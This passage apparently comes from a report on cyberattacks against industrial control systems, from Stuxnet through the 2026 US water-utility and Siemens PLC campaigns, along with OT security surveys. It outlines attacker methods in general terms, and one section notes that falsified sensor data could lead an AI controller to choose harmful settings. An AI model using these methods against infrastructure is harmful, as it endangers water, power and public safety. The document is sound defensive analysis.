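Some experts think AI is removing the expertise barrier. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts. Thomas pointed out that they do not get impatient. An attacker without industrial training could leave an agent to study an unfamiliar plant for weeks.

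Others argue that attackers' need for detailed knowledge of the process still limits the damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) states this position in its headline, but covers research by the security company Kaspersky, which expects the protection to weaken. Kaspersky is concerned that industrial companies are putting their OT problems to public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up there. This is more speculative than the test results, because AI developers would have to train on those conversations or someone would have to steal them.

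Much of the disagreement comes from not separating two kinds of process knowledge. An attacker needs both general knowledge, such as how a PLC works and what its messages mean, and knowledge of the particular site. The Dragos contest and the Booz Allen tests suggest that AI can now supply most of the general knowledge. The evidence that it can supply site-specific knowledge is weaker. At the pumping station, a model with access to the SCADA screen could find the set points of 3 and 4.5 metres within minutes. The float switch has no network connection, and its height may appear only on a paper drawing in the engineer's office. A model without information about the switch might raise the stop level to 5.1 metres and cause only an unexplained pump shutdown at 4.8 metres.

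AI is not the only reason that the complexity of industrial sites is becoming a weaker barrier to attackers. Dragos found that attackers were already mapping the control loops of critical infrastructure in 2025, which SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* presents as the end of the period when this complexity gave sites some protection. These groups gather site-specific knowledge themselves by taking configuration and alarm files from the plant, and an AI model could help them interpret the files faster. Attackers have also begun to use AI in practice. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that US agencies warned in August 2026 of AI-written scripts aimed at Siemens PLCs.

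The difficulty of an attack also depends on the type of harm intended. An attacker who wants to wreck a machine that would take months to replace has to know its physical limits and get past its safety system, while breaking a controller may be enough to interrupt a service. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands that even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt them. An unskilled attacker who follows bad advice from an AI model could therefore cause an outage by accident.

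Results from the 2026 models strengthen the case for the first view, mainly for access and short interruptions. In April, the best model AISI had tested could not get past the office part of an OT range. By December, two models could cross a much better protected office network every time, as long as nobody was defending it. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. The clearest physical loss in any of these tests is Forescout's PLC, which the researchers seem to have broken unintentionally. For now, the need for site-specific knowledge and the presence of independent safety systems probably prevent many attackers from destroying equipment, but operators should not rely on them to keep the service running.

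### Less time to patch

When a supplier publishes a fix for a flaw in a PLC, attackers also learn that the flaw exists. They then have to build a working attack, often separately for each model of PLC, and this delay has given operators time to test and install the fix. Forescout's experiment suggests that AI can shorten the delay considerably, although the experiment started from an existing attack and did not measure the time from a fix's publication to a working attack.

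Suppose the operator of the pumping station needs 30 days to test and install a fix. If attackers need 60 days to develop an attack, the operator finishes 30 days before they do. If AI cuts the attackers' development time to two days, the PLC is exposed for 28 days, even though the operator works as fast as before.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by advising organisations to patch within hours and reduce what they expose to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. An office may be able to patch that fast, but an operator would have to skip its usual tests to patch a PLC within hours.

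Fixes can be delayed even when they are technically easy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe an earlier assessment in which CAI found that outsiders could change the settings of Ecoforest heat pumps. They say they told the company in June 2025 and that the weaknesses were still there more than 120 days later, including some that a configuration change would have fixed without downtime.

For most OT systems, reducing exposure is more practical than patching immediately. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* describes sites where internet-facing remote-access equipment sits so close to the production network that attackers can move easily from one to the other. If a pumping station has such a connection, the operator can often close it on the day the supplier announces a flaw, while the PLC keeps running the pump with its existing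 settings. Field staff may have to visit more often until the next planned outage, when they can install the tested patch.

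## Incidents in which attacks crossed between computers and equipment

Attackers reached industrial equipment through computers long before AI models could help them. Those attacks involved working safety systems, field staff who could operate equipment by hand, and customers who lost water or power, so they provide evidence that the tests do not.

News reports use the word "attack" for events with very different consequences. In reconnaissance, an intruder studies the equipment or tests their access without changing how the process runs. Disruption interrupts a service or cuts staff off from their controls, but the equipment still works once they regain control. Damage means someone has to repair or replace equipment. At the pumping station, an intruder who copies the PLC's program is doing reconnaissance, one who locks staff out causes disruption, and one who runs the pump dry until it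 burns out causes damage.

### Attacks from 2010 to 2021

| Attack | Way in | Equipment and physical result | How service returned | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Probably USB drives, since the plant's network had no internet connection | Infected PLCs changed the speed of uranium centrifuges, and about 1,000 seem to have broken | Staff replaced the centrifuges | Iran's nuclear agency |
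| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Infected email attachments, then stolen passwords | Attackers opened breakers at about 30 substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | Field staff closed the breakers by hand | Three regional power companies |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | The grid company's office network | Malware opened breakers at one large substation, and part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour | Staff restored power by hand | The national grid company |
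| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | The office network, then an engineering workstation | Malware reached the safety controllers, which shut down a petrochemical plant | The owner restarted the plant after an investigation | The owner, and Schneider Electric, which made the safety system |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, 2021 | A stolen password for remote access | Ransomware locked office computers, and the company stopped its fuel pipeline for about five days | The company restarted the pipeline in stages | Colonial, with federal agencies |

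Stuxnet caused the clearest damage. It changed the speed of centrifuges while showing staff normal readings, so they had no reason to intervene. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted making it.

In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, intruders took over control-room computers and opened the breakers while staff watched. They also corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations. Power returned within hours because field staff could still close the breakers by hand, but the power companies had to run substations manually for weeks. The malware used in the 2016 attack could send commands to grid equipment without a person operating a hijacked computer. US prosecutors have charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

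The Triton attackers probably shut the plant down by mistake. Their malware caused a fault in the safety controllers, which then stopped the process as designed. Each controller had a physical key that could have blocked changes to its program, but somebody had left the key in the "Program" position. The US Treasury later imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute over the malware.

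There is no evidence that the Colonial Pipeline attackers reached the pipeline's controls. Managers stopped the pipeline themselves because they could not be sure how far the ransomware had spread. Fuel shortages and panic-buying followed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks*, 2026). An attack on IT alone can therefore deprive customers of a physical service.

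### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant in Poland. The plant supplied heat to almost 500,000 customers, according to Newsday.

CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, published the official report a month later. The attackers entered the wind and solar farms' networks through internet-facing firewalls that allowed remote logins without a second proof of identity. They then corrupted the controllers' software and erased files. The farms kept producing electricity, but the grid companies could not monitor or control them remotely until staff repaired or replaced the controllers.

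The attackers spent months inside the heat and power plant's network before trying to erase its computers. Security software blocked the attempt, and the heat stayed on. ASIS International's headline, *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid in December*, is accurate for the heat plant but not for the farms, where the attackers damaged control equipment without causing a power cut.

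Jonathan Ellison, a British official, wrote that Polish colleagues had compared the attempted disruption to arson, according to Industrial News' *NCSC urges CNI to plan cyber response*. The comparison fits because the attackers demanded no money and seem to have wanted only to destroy.

Poland said evidence linked the hackers directly to Russia's intelligence services, but analysts disagree about which one. CERT Polska found connections to a group that other governments associate with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security company ESET suspected a group from Russian military intelligence.

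### The April 2026 advisory

Four sets of events in 2026 differ in how far the attackers got and in how certain we can be about who they were.

| Event | Most serious known outcome | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on PLCs in several US sectors, advisory of April | Disruption, with shutdown and alarm logic disabled | US agencies formally blame an Iranian-affiliated group |
| Attacks on US water systems, July | Disruption, including pressure loss and flooding | Iran suspected, no formal attribution |
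| Shutdown of a British generator, July | Disruption for four days | Iran suspected, according to newspapers |
| Activity against Siemens PLCs, advisory of August | Reconnaissance and preparation | None |

Iran-linked attacks on American water and energy systems increased after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water* (2026). On 7 April, the FBI and six other US government bodies issued a joint warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and expanded it on 22 July.

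The attackers used rented servers and the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to PLCs that anyone could reach from the internet. They copied each PLC's project file, which holds its program and settings, and then altered or deleted parts of it. They also falsified what staff saw on their screens. The victims included local governments, water utilities and energy companies.

Some of the changes disabled the logic that shuts equipment down or sounds an alarm. At one victim, the attackers left the program's ordinary functions in place but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. Staff at the pumping station might notice nothing after such a change, because the pump would still start at 3 metres. But it would no longer stop at 4.5 metres and no alarm would sound, leaving only the float switch to prevent an overflow.

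This technique could do more harm than any other attackers are known to have tried in 2026, but its known results were modest. The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss "in a few cases". They describe no injuries or wrecked machinery, and they do not name the operators or explain how the operators recovered.

The agencies compare the campaign to one by CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Starting in November 2023, CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 devices in the United States. At a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, it made machines display anti-Israel messages. The group behind the 2026 attacks probably began preparing before the war, since the agencies link seven internet addresses to it from January 2025.

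### Water systems in July 2026

Four days after the agencies expanded their warning, attacks began on more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Within ten days, utilities in at least 12 states had reported attacks, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks target water systems in at least 12 states* (2026). The table lists the cases with the clearest public accounts.

| Place | What failed | Effect on customers | Recovery |
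|---|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | The pump at the treatment plant | The town asked its 1,700 residents to save water and drew on a storage tank | Staff took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours |
| Clayton County, Georgia | A pump station | Pressure fell, and officials told customers to boil their water | Service returned within hours, and tests confirmed that the water was safe |
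| Two utilities in New Jersey | Remote monitoring and control | None | Staff switched to manual operation |

McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran* that Braham's staff first treated the failure as an ordinary fault and learned it was part of a wider attack only after contacting the state's IT teams. Clayton County's case was more serious because its water authority serves nearly 300,000 customers, according to SAN's *12 states, 100 towns*. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so an attack on a pump can threaten water quality even if nobody touches the treatment chemicals.

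Most of the other cases were milder. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, all of which were still operating safely, according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks on its water* (2026). The attack in Rapid City, South Dakota, affected a specialised pump in the wastewater system.

According to the FBI and US Environmental Protection Agency's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the attackers reached two older series of Rockwell PLC, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, over the internet. They changed the PLCs' network addresses so that the SCADA software could no longer find them, and set new passwords so that staff could not log in to change the addresses back. McLaughlin reports that the attackers looked for devices with no extra protection, some of which still had their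 factory passwords.

Many of the PLCs were online through cellular modems. CISA (2026) warned that operators, suppliers and integrators had installed unrecorded modems that routine security scans might miss. Such a modem may sit in a roadside cabinet that the IT department has never seen, and the field staff who know it is there may not think of it as a way into the network. An inventory that IT and field staff compile together would be more likely to include it.

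Manual operation quickly restored the water but not remote control. American University describes utilities that shut down their control computers and sent staff to run equipment by hand. Some had to continue this for a sustained period, according to CISA. That is hard for a small utility like the one in Cavendish, Vermont, whose two water and wastewater operators could not stand beside several pumps day and night for weeks.

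Cedar Rapids, Iowa, largely avoided the problem because its water system is not connected to the internet. Its utilities director, Roy Hesemann, told reporters that several people had recommended connecting it and that he had always refused.

### Why the pumps stopped

A PLC's program should keep running if someone changes the PLC's address and password, just as it does when the link to the control room fails, so the public accounts do not fully explain why pumps in Minnesota and Georgia stopped. *NO EXPLOIT REQUIRED*, an independent blog post by cyberwarrior76, makes this point and also argues that journalists have merged two separate campaigns into one.

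One plausible explanation is that some PLCs depend on readings from others. For example, a PLC at the tank on the hill might send level readings to a second PLC beside the pump. If an attacker changes the first PLC's address, the second stops receiving readings, and its program may stop the pump as a precaution. The FBI and EPA say the effect depended on whether a PLC monitored or controlled equipment and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

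Attackers may also have changed some programs directly. At least one organisation found altered PLC programs at several sites. A utility that only resets the address and password could therefore leave a harmful program running, and a backup made after the break-in may contain the same changes.

Some evidence supports the argument that there were two campaigns. The attackers in the April advisory used manufacturers' software to edit programs on newer Rockwell models and on PLCs from Schneider Electric and Siemens, while the July attackers mostly locked staff out of MicroLogix PLCs. But one group could have used both methods, and the altered programs in July resemble the earlier attacks. For operators, a defence against one method may not stop the other. A key in the "Run" position, for instance, prevents changes to the program but may not stop an attacker from blocking the connection to the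 control room.

### Who carried out the July attacks

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August that US intelligence agencies were confident the IRGC was behind the July attacks, but that the government had not formally attributed them. Officials said this was because analysts were still debating which group within the IRGC was responsible, and because some officials may have been reluctant to contradict President Trump, who had said he did not think the attack was Iranian. Minnesota officials called the attacks coordinated but were not certain that one group had carried out all of them.

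Claims of responsibility do little to identify the attackers. A group calling itself APT Iran took credit for the Minnesota attacks and said it was working with CyberAv3ngers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FBI lists "APT Iran" as another name for CyberAv3ngers, so the two may be the same people. APT Iran also said it had access to power grids and telecommunications systems. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, considers Iran the likely culprit based on past behaviour, but warns that Iranian groups often exaggerate their achievements.

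Nobody has established why Minnesota suffered so many attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) suggests a political motive, because the state was prominent in that year's elections. A shared supplier would be a simpler explanation. The FBI and EPA noted that some victims had similar networks set up by outside companies, so an attacker who found a weakness in one could exploit it in others. The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks* reports a data breach at Micro-Comm, which supplies control systems to water utilities. The FBI told the company that the breach was opportunistic, and Micro-Comm advised its customers to change their passwords. This does not prove that the stolen data contributed to the July attacks.

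*Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported on 4 December that a prolific group had expanded its capabilities and that researchers now considered it a larger concern.

### The British generator

In the same month as the attacks on American water systems, a cyberattack reportedly shut down a small British power plant for four days. The Telegraph first reported the incident on 22 August. The government confirmed an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said there had been no risk to the wider energy system, according to The Irish Times (2026).

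There is no public information on how the attackers got in, what equipment they affected or how the plant recovered. According to TrendAI, a security company's blog, nobody has publicly identified the plant. It was down for four days, much longer than the outages in Braham and Clayton County. The attack may have damaged something, or the operator may have kept the plant off while it checked every controller. A small generator can stay off that long because other power stations replace its output, but a town cannot go four days without water.

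The operator reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. After the story became public, the government briefed the heads of energy companies on how to protect their sites. Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports* attributes the claim of an Iranian link to newspapers. SecurityWeek found that later articles relied largely on the Telegraph's account, so they add little independent evidence. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, lists the case among disruptive and destructive attacks.

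### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August, five US agencies published advisory AA26-231A, the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). They warned that unidentified attackers were using internet scanning services to find exposed Siemens PLCs. The attackers used AI to write Python scripts, which they disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts used snap7, a free software library for communicating with Siemens equipment, and could read and change a PLC's memory, settings and program.

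The agencies reported no physical damage and judged that the attackers were studying their targets and preparing for later attacks. But the attackers were also writing to data blocks, the parts of memory where a program keeps its values. At the pumping station, a data block might hold the set points of 3 and 4.5 metres. An intruder who changed one of them as a test could accidentally make the tank overflow.

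The targeted models include safety versions of the S7-1500, which can combine ordinary control and safety functions, so an intruder may be able to interfere with both.

How much the AI contributed is unclear. The agencies wrote that it dramatically reduces the expertise and time an attacker needs, but they gave no measurements and did not explain how they knew AI had written the scripts. A competent programmer could have written similar ones with snap7. Siemens said the advisory described no new vulnerabilities, according to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*. AI probably reduced the time and skill the attackers needed, which is consistent with Forescout's experiment on WAGO PLCs, but it does not seem to have given them a new way to break in.

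Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the activity was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half would take little effort. The July attacks support that second claim, at least for disruption, because changing an address and a password takes little skill once an attacker has found an exposed PLC.

### Physical attacks that disable digital services

On 1 March 2026, during Iran's retaliation for the American and Israeli bombing, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike landed close enough to damage one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting. Banks, payment companies and other businesses that used the data centres had trouble providing their services.

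Amazon divides its data centres in each region into separate zones so that customers' systems can keep running if one zone fails. The strikes in the Emirates disabled much of two of the three zones at once. The zones had separate buildings and power, which protects against a fire or an equipment fault, but one military campaign could reach them all. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Customers who already kept copies in another region could recover quickly, while the others had to wait for repairs or rebuild their systems elsewhere.

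Cybersecurity staff could have done little to stop a drone, but they could have planned for the loss of a cloud region. An operator whose learned controller runs in the cloud needs the same kind of plan. If the pumping station received its set points from one of the damaged data centres, the PLC would need to keep working with its last safe settings, much as Google's cooling system returns to ordinary automatic rules when staff switch off the AI.

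In an older case, in April 2013, attackers cut fibre-optic cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, which interrupted telephone service, including some emergency calls. They then fired rifles at the substation and damaged 17 transformers. The power company, PG&E, avoided a major blackout by routing electricity around the site, but repairs took almost a month. A telephone company, emergency services and the police also had to respond to the attack. Nobody has been convicted of it.

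Attackers might also disrupt a data centre by attacking its utilities. Jake Braun, a former White House cybersecurity official, told McLaughlin that Iran may have wanted to show that it could cut off the water to American data centres. None of the known July outages affected a data centre, but many data centres use water for cooling, so their operators have reason to ask how well the local water company protects its pumps.

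### What incident records leave out

Counts of the July attacks vary by source and method. Small Wars Journal reproduces a CSIS count that adds up to 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. The original analysis, *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), relied partly on press reports. Just over a week later, CISA announced that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems during July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because a targeted system may have suffered no effect, but a count based on press reports would probably still have left out many cases.

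A utility's risk is hard to estimate even from the larger figure. The United States has more than 150,000 water systems, so CISA's count included about one in 1,500. The chance of an attack was higher for utilities with a PLC exposed to the internet and presumably much lower for the rest, but nobody has published the number of exposed PLCs.

Secrecy also delays information that other operators could use. The British incident took about a month to become public. According to Newsday, Danish authorities disclosed only in December 2025 that a cyberattack in 2024 had left some houses without water. Operators may keep quiet to protect an investigation or their reputation, and governments may not want to confirm an enemy's success. Meanwhile, another operator with the same equipment may leave it exposed.

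Some attacks go unrecorded because nobody recognises them. If a pump stops and staff restart it by hand, they may log a fault and move on, as Braham's staff might have done if other towns had not reported the same problem. An intruder who causes no outage is even harder to notice. US officials say that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has hidden in American infrastructure for years so that it could cause disruption in a future conflict. Incident counts therefore underrepresent attackers who stay hidden, and these may be more dangerous than the ones who are noticed.

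Counts of attacks also miss incidents that fall outside their definitions. *Recent Cyber Attacks on US Infrastructure Underscore Vulnerability of Critical US Systems* (2024), from the US intelligence office CTIIC, counted 29 attacks on industrial control systems by CyberAv3ngers and seven by pro-Russian groups over five months, but excluded ransomware against critical infrastructure. A count under this rule would omit the Colonial Pipeline attack, which affected the public much more than a defaced control screen does.

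Dramatic cases attract most of the attention. CSIS rated the Georgia attack medium in severity and all the others lower, yet much of the coverage concerned what might happen if hackers poisoned the water. Experienced water operators told McLaughlin that poisoning a supply remotely might be difficult. People who study cyberattacks may also give too little attention to physical sabotage. Newsday describes four recent cyberattacks on heating, power and water in Europe as part of more than 155 incidents, including arson and espionage, that Western officials link to Russia or its proxies.

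Some accounts of these incidents are wrong. For example, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, referred to the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid as Stuxnet. Stuxnet was a separate attack on centrifuges, with different suspects, and did not cause the blackout in Ukraine.

### Attacks through AI controllers

No public account appears to describe an attacker reaching industrial equipment at a working plant through a learned controller or a language-model agent, though researchers have shown in laboratories that attacks through AI are possible. The attacker in the August advisory used AI as a tool, but the targets were ordinary PLCs.

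This absence is weak evidence that AI controllers are secure, because few sites seem to have them. If one industrial site in 200 used a learned controller and attackers chose 100 sites at random, there would be about a 61% chance that none of the 100 had one. Attackers also have easier options than deceiving a model, such as logging in to a PLC with a factory password.

An AI controller's part in an attack might also go unrecorded. The attackers in the April advisory falsified data on SCADA displays. If an AI controller had used the same data, it could have chosen harmful settings. Investigators would find an exposed PLC and altered values, and would probably record an attack on a PLC. To identify the controller's part, they would need a log of the readings it received and the commands it sent.

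## Surveys and exercises on who is responsible and how well organisations cope

Braham's staff learned that their failed pump was part of an attack only after they contacted the state's IT teams. How soon an operator links a failure to an attack depends partly on how it divides work among its staff, which incident reports rarely describe. Surveys cover many more organisations, but they collect opinions and estimates. Exercises come closer to showing how people behave under pressure, although the failures are simulated.

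### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose a door alarm goes off at a pumping station at two in the morning, and five minutes later someone logs in to the PLC from an unfamiliar laptop. Either event alone is probably harmless, since wind can rattle a door and a contractor may have a new laptop. The response depends on how the operator has organised its security.

| Arrangement | How it works | What happens to the two warnings |
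|---|---|---|
| Separate departments | Guards, cybersecurity staff and engineers report to different managers | Each department records its own warning, and nobody compares them |
| Coordinating committee | The departments stay separate, but their managers meet regularly | The managers may notice the match at their next meeting |
| Shared operations centre | Staff from several departments watch alarms together | Someone can see both warnings within minutes |
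| One chief for all security | Guards and cybersecurity staff report to the same executive | The chief can order a joint response if someone passes on both warnings |

An operator can combine these arrangements, but it can also run a shared centre without a single chief, or have one chief lead two teams that never see each other's alarms.

Comparing physical and digital warnings is useful because false ones rarely coincide. Suppose the operator has ten stations, and each produces two false door alarms and three odd but harmless logins a week, at random times. Staff cannot investigate all 50 warnings thoroughly each week. But a door alarm and a login would occur within ten minutes of each other at the same station only about once every eight weeks, so staff could follow up every match.

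CISA's 2021 guide to joining security departments gives examples such as an intruder who enters a building and plugs in a USB stick with malware, and an attacker who takes over the air conditioning to overheat the servers. In an interview for ASIS International's *Cybersecurity and Physical Security Convergence*, CISA argued that divisions working in isolation lack a full view of the threats, which makes successful attacks more likely. It recommended formal collaboration between the departments of the chief security officer, who is usually responsible for guards and buildings, and the chief information security officer. This doesn't require merging the departments. A guide that HSToday describes similarly encourages organisations to merge their assessments of physical and digital risk, and offers several ways to arrange the departments.

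CISA bases its case on how attacks work. This gives operators a good reason to share warnings, but it can't show how much risk any particular arrangement would remove.

### How many organisations have merged

*The State of Security Convergence in the United States, Europe, and India* (2020) reports an early 2019 survey of more than 1,000 senior professionals by the ASIS Foundation, the research arm of ASIS International. Only 24% of respondents had combined physical security and cybersecurity. According to ASIS International's *How Converged Are Corporate Security Functions?*, security managers had discussed putting both in a single department for well over a decade before anyone studied in depth how many companies had done so.

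The foundation also asked about business continuity, the planning that keeps a company working through a disruption. With this included as a third function, 52% of organisations had combined at least two of the three. Of the 48% that had combined none, 70%, or about a third of the whole sample, had no plans to do so, according to FMLink.

ASIS International's *Convergence* reports that in a later study by the foundation, 29.3% of organisations had fully converged, 31.2% had partly converged and 39.5% had not. Most of the partial mergers combined physical security with business continuity and left cybersecurity separate. If "fully" means all three functions, between 29% and 45% had joined physical security and cybersecurity. That is more than the earlier 24%, but different people answered, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

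These shares measure how common merging is, not whether it made the companies more secure. AlertEnterprise sponsored the 2019 study, according to ASIS International's *New ASIS Foundation Research Explores the State of Security Convergence*. AlertEnterprise sells software that links building access to IT systems, so it benefits if companies join the two.

The larger problem for critical infrastructure is that the studies cover companies in general and leave out the engineers. A water company could count as fully converged because its guards, cybersecurity staff and continuity planners share an office, even if none of them knows that the tank has a float switch.

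### Who is responsible for OT security

The security company Fortinet surveys OT professionals every year, and more than 700 took part in 2026. In Fortinet's *2026 State of Operational Technology and Cybersecurity Report* (2026), 60% of respondents said the CISO and the chief information officer had ultimate responsibility for OT security, down from 69% in 2025. Springer (2026), a marketing director at Fortinet, attributes the same 60% to the CISO alone in *While OT security is maturing, risk is not slowing down*. SiliconANGLE's *Fortinet report shows C-suite now owns operational technology cybersecurity* (2025) gives a different figure for 2025, reporting that 52% of organisations made the CISO or chief security officer directly responsible, up from 16% in 2022.

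The exact share therefore depends on which executives Fortinet counts together. The rise since 2022 is large enough to suggest a real shift from plant managers to executives. Springer suggests that the recent fall came about because some companies now have good enough programmes to hand the job to other senior leaders, but a different mix of respondents could also explain it.

Companies' stated plans are a poor guide to what they will do. In 2025, 69% of respondents said their companies had given the job to the CISO, and 80% of the others said theirs would do so within a year. If those companies had followed through, the share would have risen to about 94%, but in the next survey it was 60%.

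Even where the law makes a company's board answerable, an executive's title does not determine who may act in an emergency. A CISO may be responsible for the security of the pumping station's PLC but have no authority to stop the pump. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a survey by the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, reports that 50% of respondents had separate IT and OT teams that coordinated their monitoring. It also reports that 57% had a security operations centre that covered OT, either jointly with IT or in parallel, and some respondents were in both groups. Only 45% said that IT security staff understood and respected the constraints of OT. Some respondents said unclear ownership between IT and OT was one reason they had not finished securing remote access.

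### The 2026 SANS survey

SANS published its ninth annual survey on 10 November 2026. It drew answers from 696 practitioners, more than twice the previous year's 330. Hinton (2026) reports in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that seven suppliers, including Claroty, Dragos and Fortinet, sponsored the work, and that several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. The table compares the two years.

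| Finding | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with an OT incident in the past year | 22% | 34% |
| Incidents detected within 24 hours | 49% | 41% |
| Incidents that affected safety | 8% | 13% |
| Incidents that involved theft of intellectual property | 6% | 31% |
| Organisations that have fully built OT into their continuity plans | About 10% | 16% |

The rise in incidents is too large to be chance. But people choose whether to take the survey, so the second group may have come from organisations that suffer or notice more incidents. The fivefold jump in stolen intellectual property, which SANS does not explain, is another sign that the respondents or the questions changed.

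The evidence for slower detection is weaker. SANS says that organisations detected more than half of incidents within a day in 2025, but Christopher's report for that year gives a total of 49%, with 27% detected within six hours and another 22% within 24 hours. SANS may have left out the 13% of incidents with an unknown detection time, which would raise the total to 56%. Only about 73 respondents reported an incident in 2025, so a fall from 49% to 41% could easily be chance, though a fall from 56% to 41% probably would not be.

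Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has* (October 2026) reported that 58% of 2,000 business and technology leaders had experienced an attack that affected their operations within a year. SANS's figure, which covered incidents of any kind, was 34%. Neither figure is the probability that a given operator will suffer an attack.

Dedicated OT monitoring tools found 38% of the incidents in the SANS survey, tools at the edge of the IT network found 31%, and people noticed 20%. The survey's sponsors have an interest in a high figure for the monitoring tools. Control-room staff, field staff or guards may be the first to see something odd, so they need to know whom to tell.

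SANS also found that a third of organisations are using AI or automation tools to make up for possible staff shortages, and that the most common investment, at 42%, is real-time detection of threats and anomalies (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). These figures combine AI with ordinary automation and mostly concern security work, so they do not measure how many operators let a model adjust equipment.

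A detector also won't replace most of what experienced staff know. In the same survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. A model might detect abnormal traffic to the PLC, but someone still has to know which valve to close and where the pump house key is.

### Running by hand for more than 48 hours

The most widely reported result of the SANS survey concerns manual fallback. SANS asked whether an organisation's critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours. The question ruled out help from central SCADA or a distributed control system, the equivalent often found in large plants. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, gives these answers:

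- 15% were fully capable.
- 34% were partly capable.
- 40% did not know.

That leaves 11%, most of whom presumably said they could not. The result does not mean that 85% of plants would stop, because "partly" could mean half the normal output, some of the sites, or 36 hours. The question is also ambiguous for sites like the pumping station, where the PLC can run the pump for weeks without SCADA. One respondent might count that as manual mode, while another might assume that the PLC had failed too and someone had to stand beside the pump.

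Many of the respondents who did not know may have been the wrong people to ask. Zorz describes them as the people who would run the manual controls, but Muncaster calls the respondents IT and security professionals, and the most common jobs in the 2025 sample were in cybersecurity. A plant manager might know the answer even if a security analyst does not. But in an attack, an analyst who advises disconnecting SCADA would still need to know how long the plant can operate without it.

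An earlier SANS Institute survey seems more encouraging, finding that 56% of organisations had documented and practised a plan for running industrial systems in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The two results can both be true, because a plan to run at half output for an afternoon would count towards the 56% but not the 15%.

The 48-hour threshold is reasonable, since Ukraine's power companies ran substations by hand for weeks after the 2015 attack, and some American water utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period in 2026. The second day is harder than the first partly because of staffing. Keeping one person at a pumping station around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four full-time jobs, so an operator with five stations would need 21 people. Overtime and borrowed staff could cover two days, but perhaps not two weeks.

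### Confidence among executives

In a separate survey, SANS asked senior security executives what would happen if attackers fully compromised their company's IT. Everyone who answered expected production to continue; 38% thought it could continue indefinitely on isolated OT systems, and 62% thought it could continue for a time under manual control.

Zorz and SANS contrast this confidence with the practitioners' doubts, but the two groups answered different questions. A company can lose its email and billing systems while SCADA keeps working. Hinton adds that SANS does not say how many executives took part. Still, it is surprising that none of them expected a halt, given what happened at Colonial Pipeline.

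The executives had done little to test their expectations. Only 14% reported routine technical checks, such as searching OT networks for hidden intruders or staging safe attacks. Enterprise IT security staff had to attend 83% of the discussion exercises about OT incidents, while plant managers, engineers and control-room staff had to attend only 58%. Companies could therefore rehearse switching to manual control without requiring the people who know how to do it to attend.

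### How long recovery takes

SANS also asked practitioners how quickly they could restore their most critical facility after an attack that forced manual operation or a complete rebuild of the control systems. In response, 27% said within a day and 25% said two to seven days. Among organisations that fully include OT in their plans and test those plans at least once a year, 46% expected to recover within a day.

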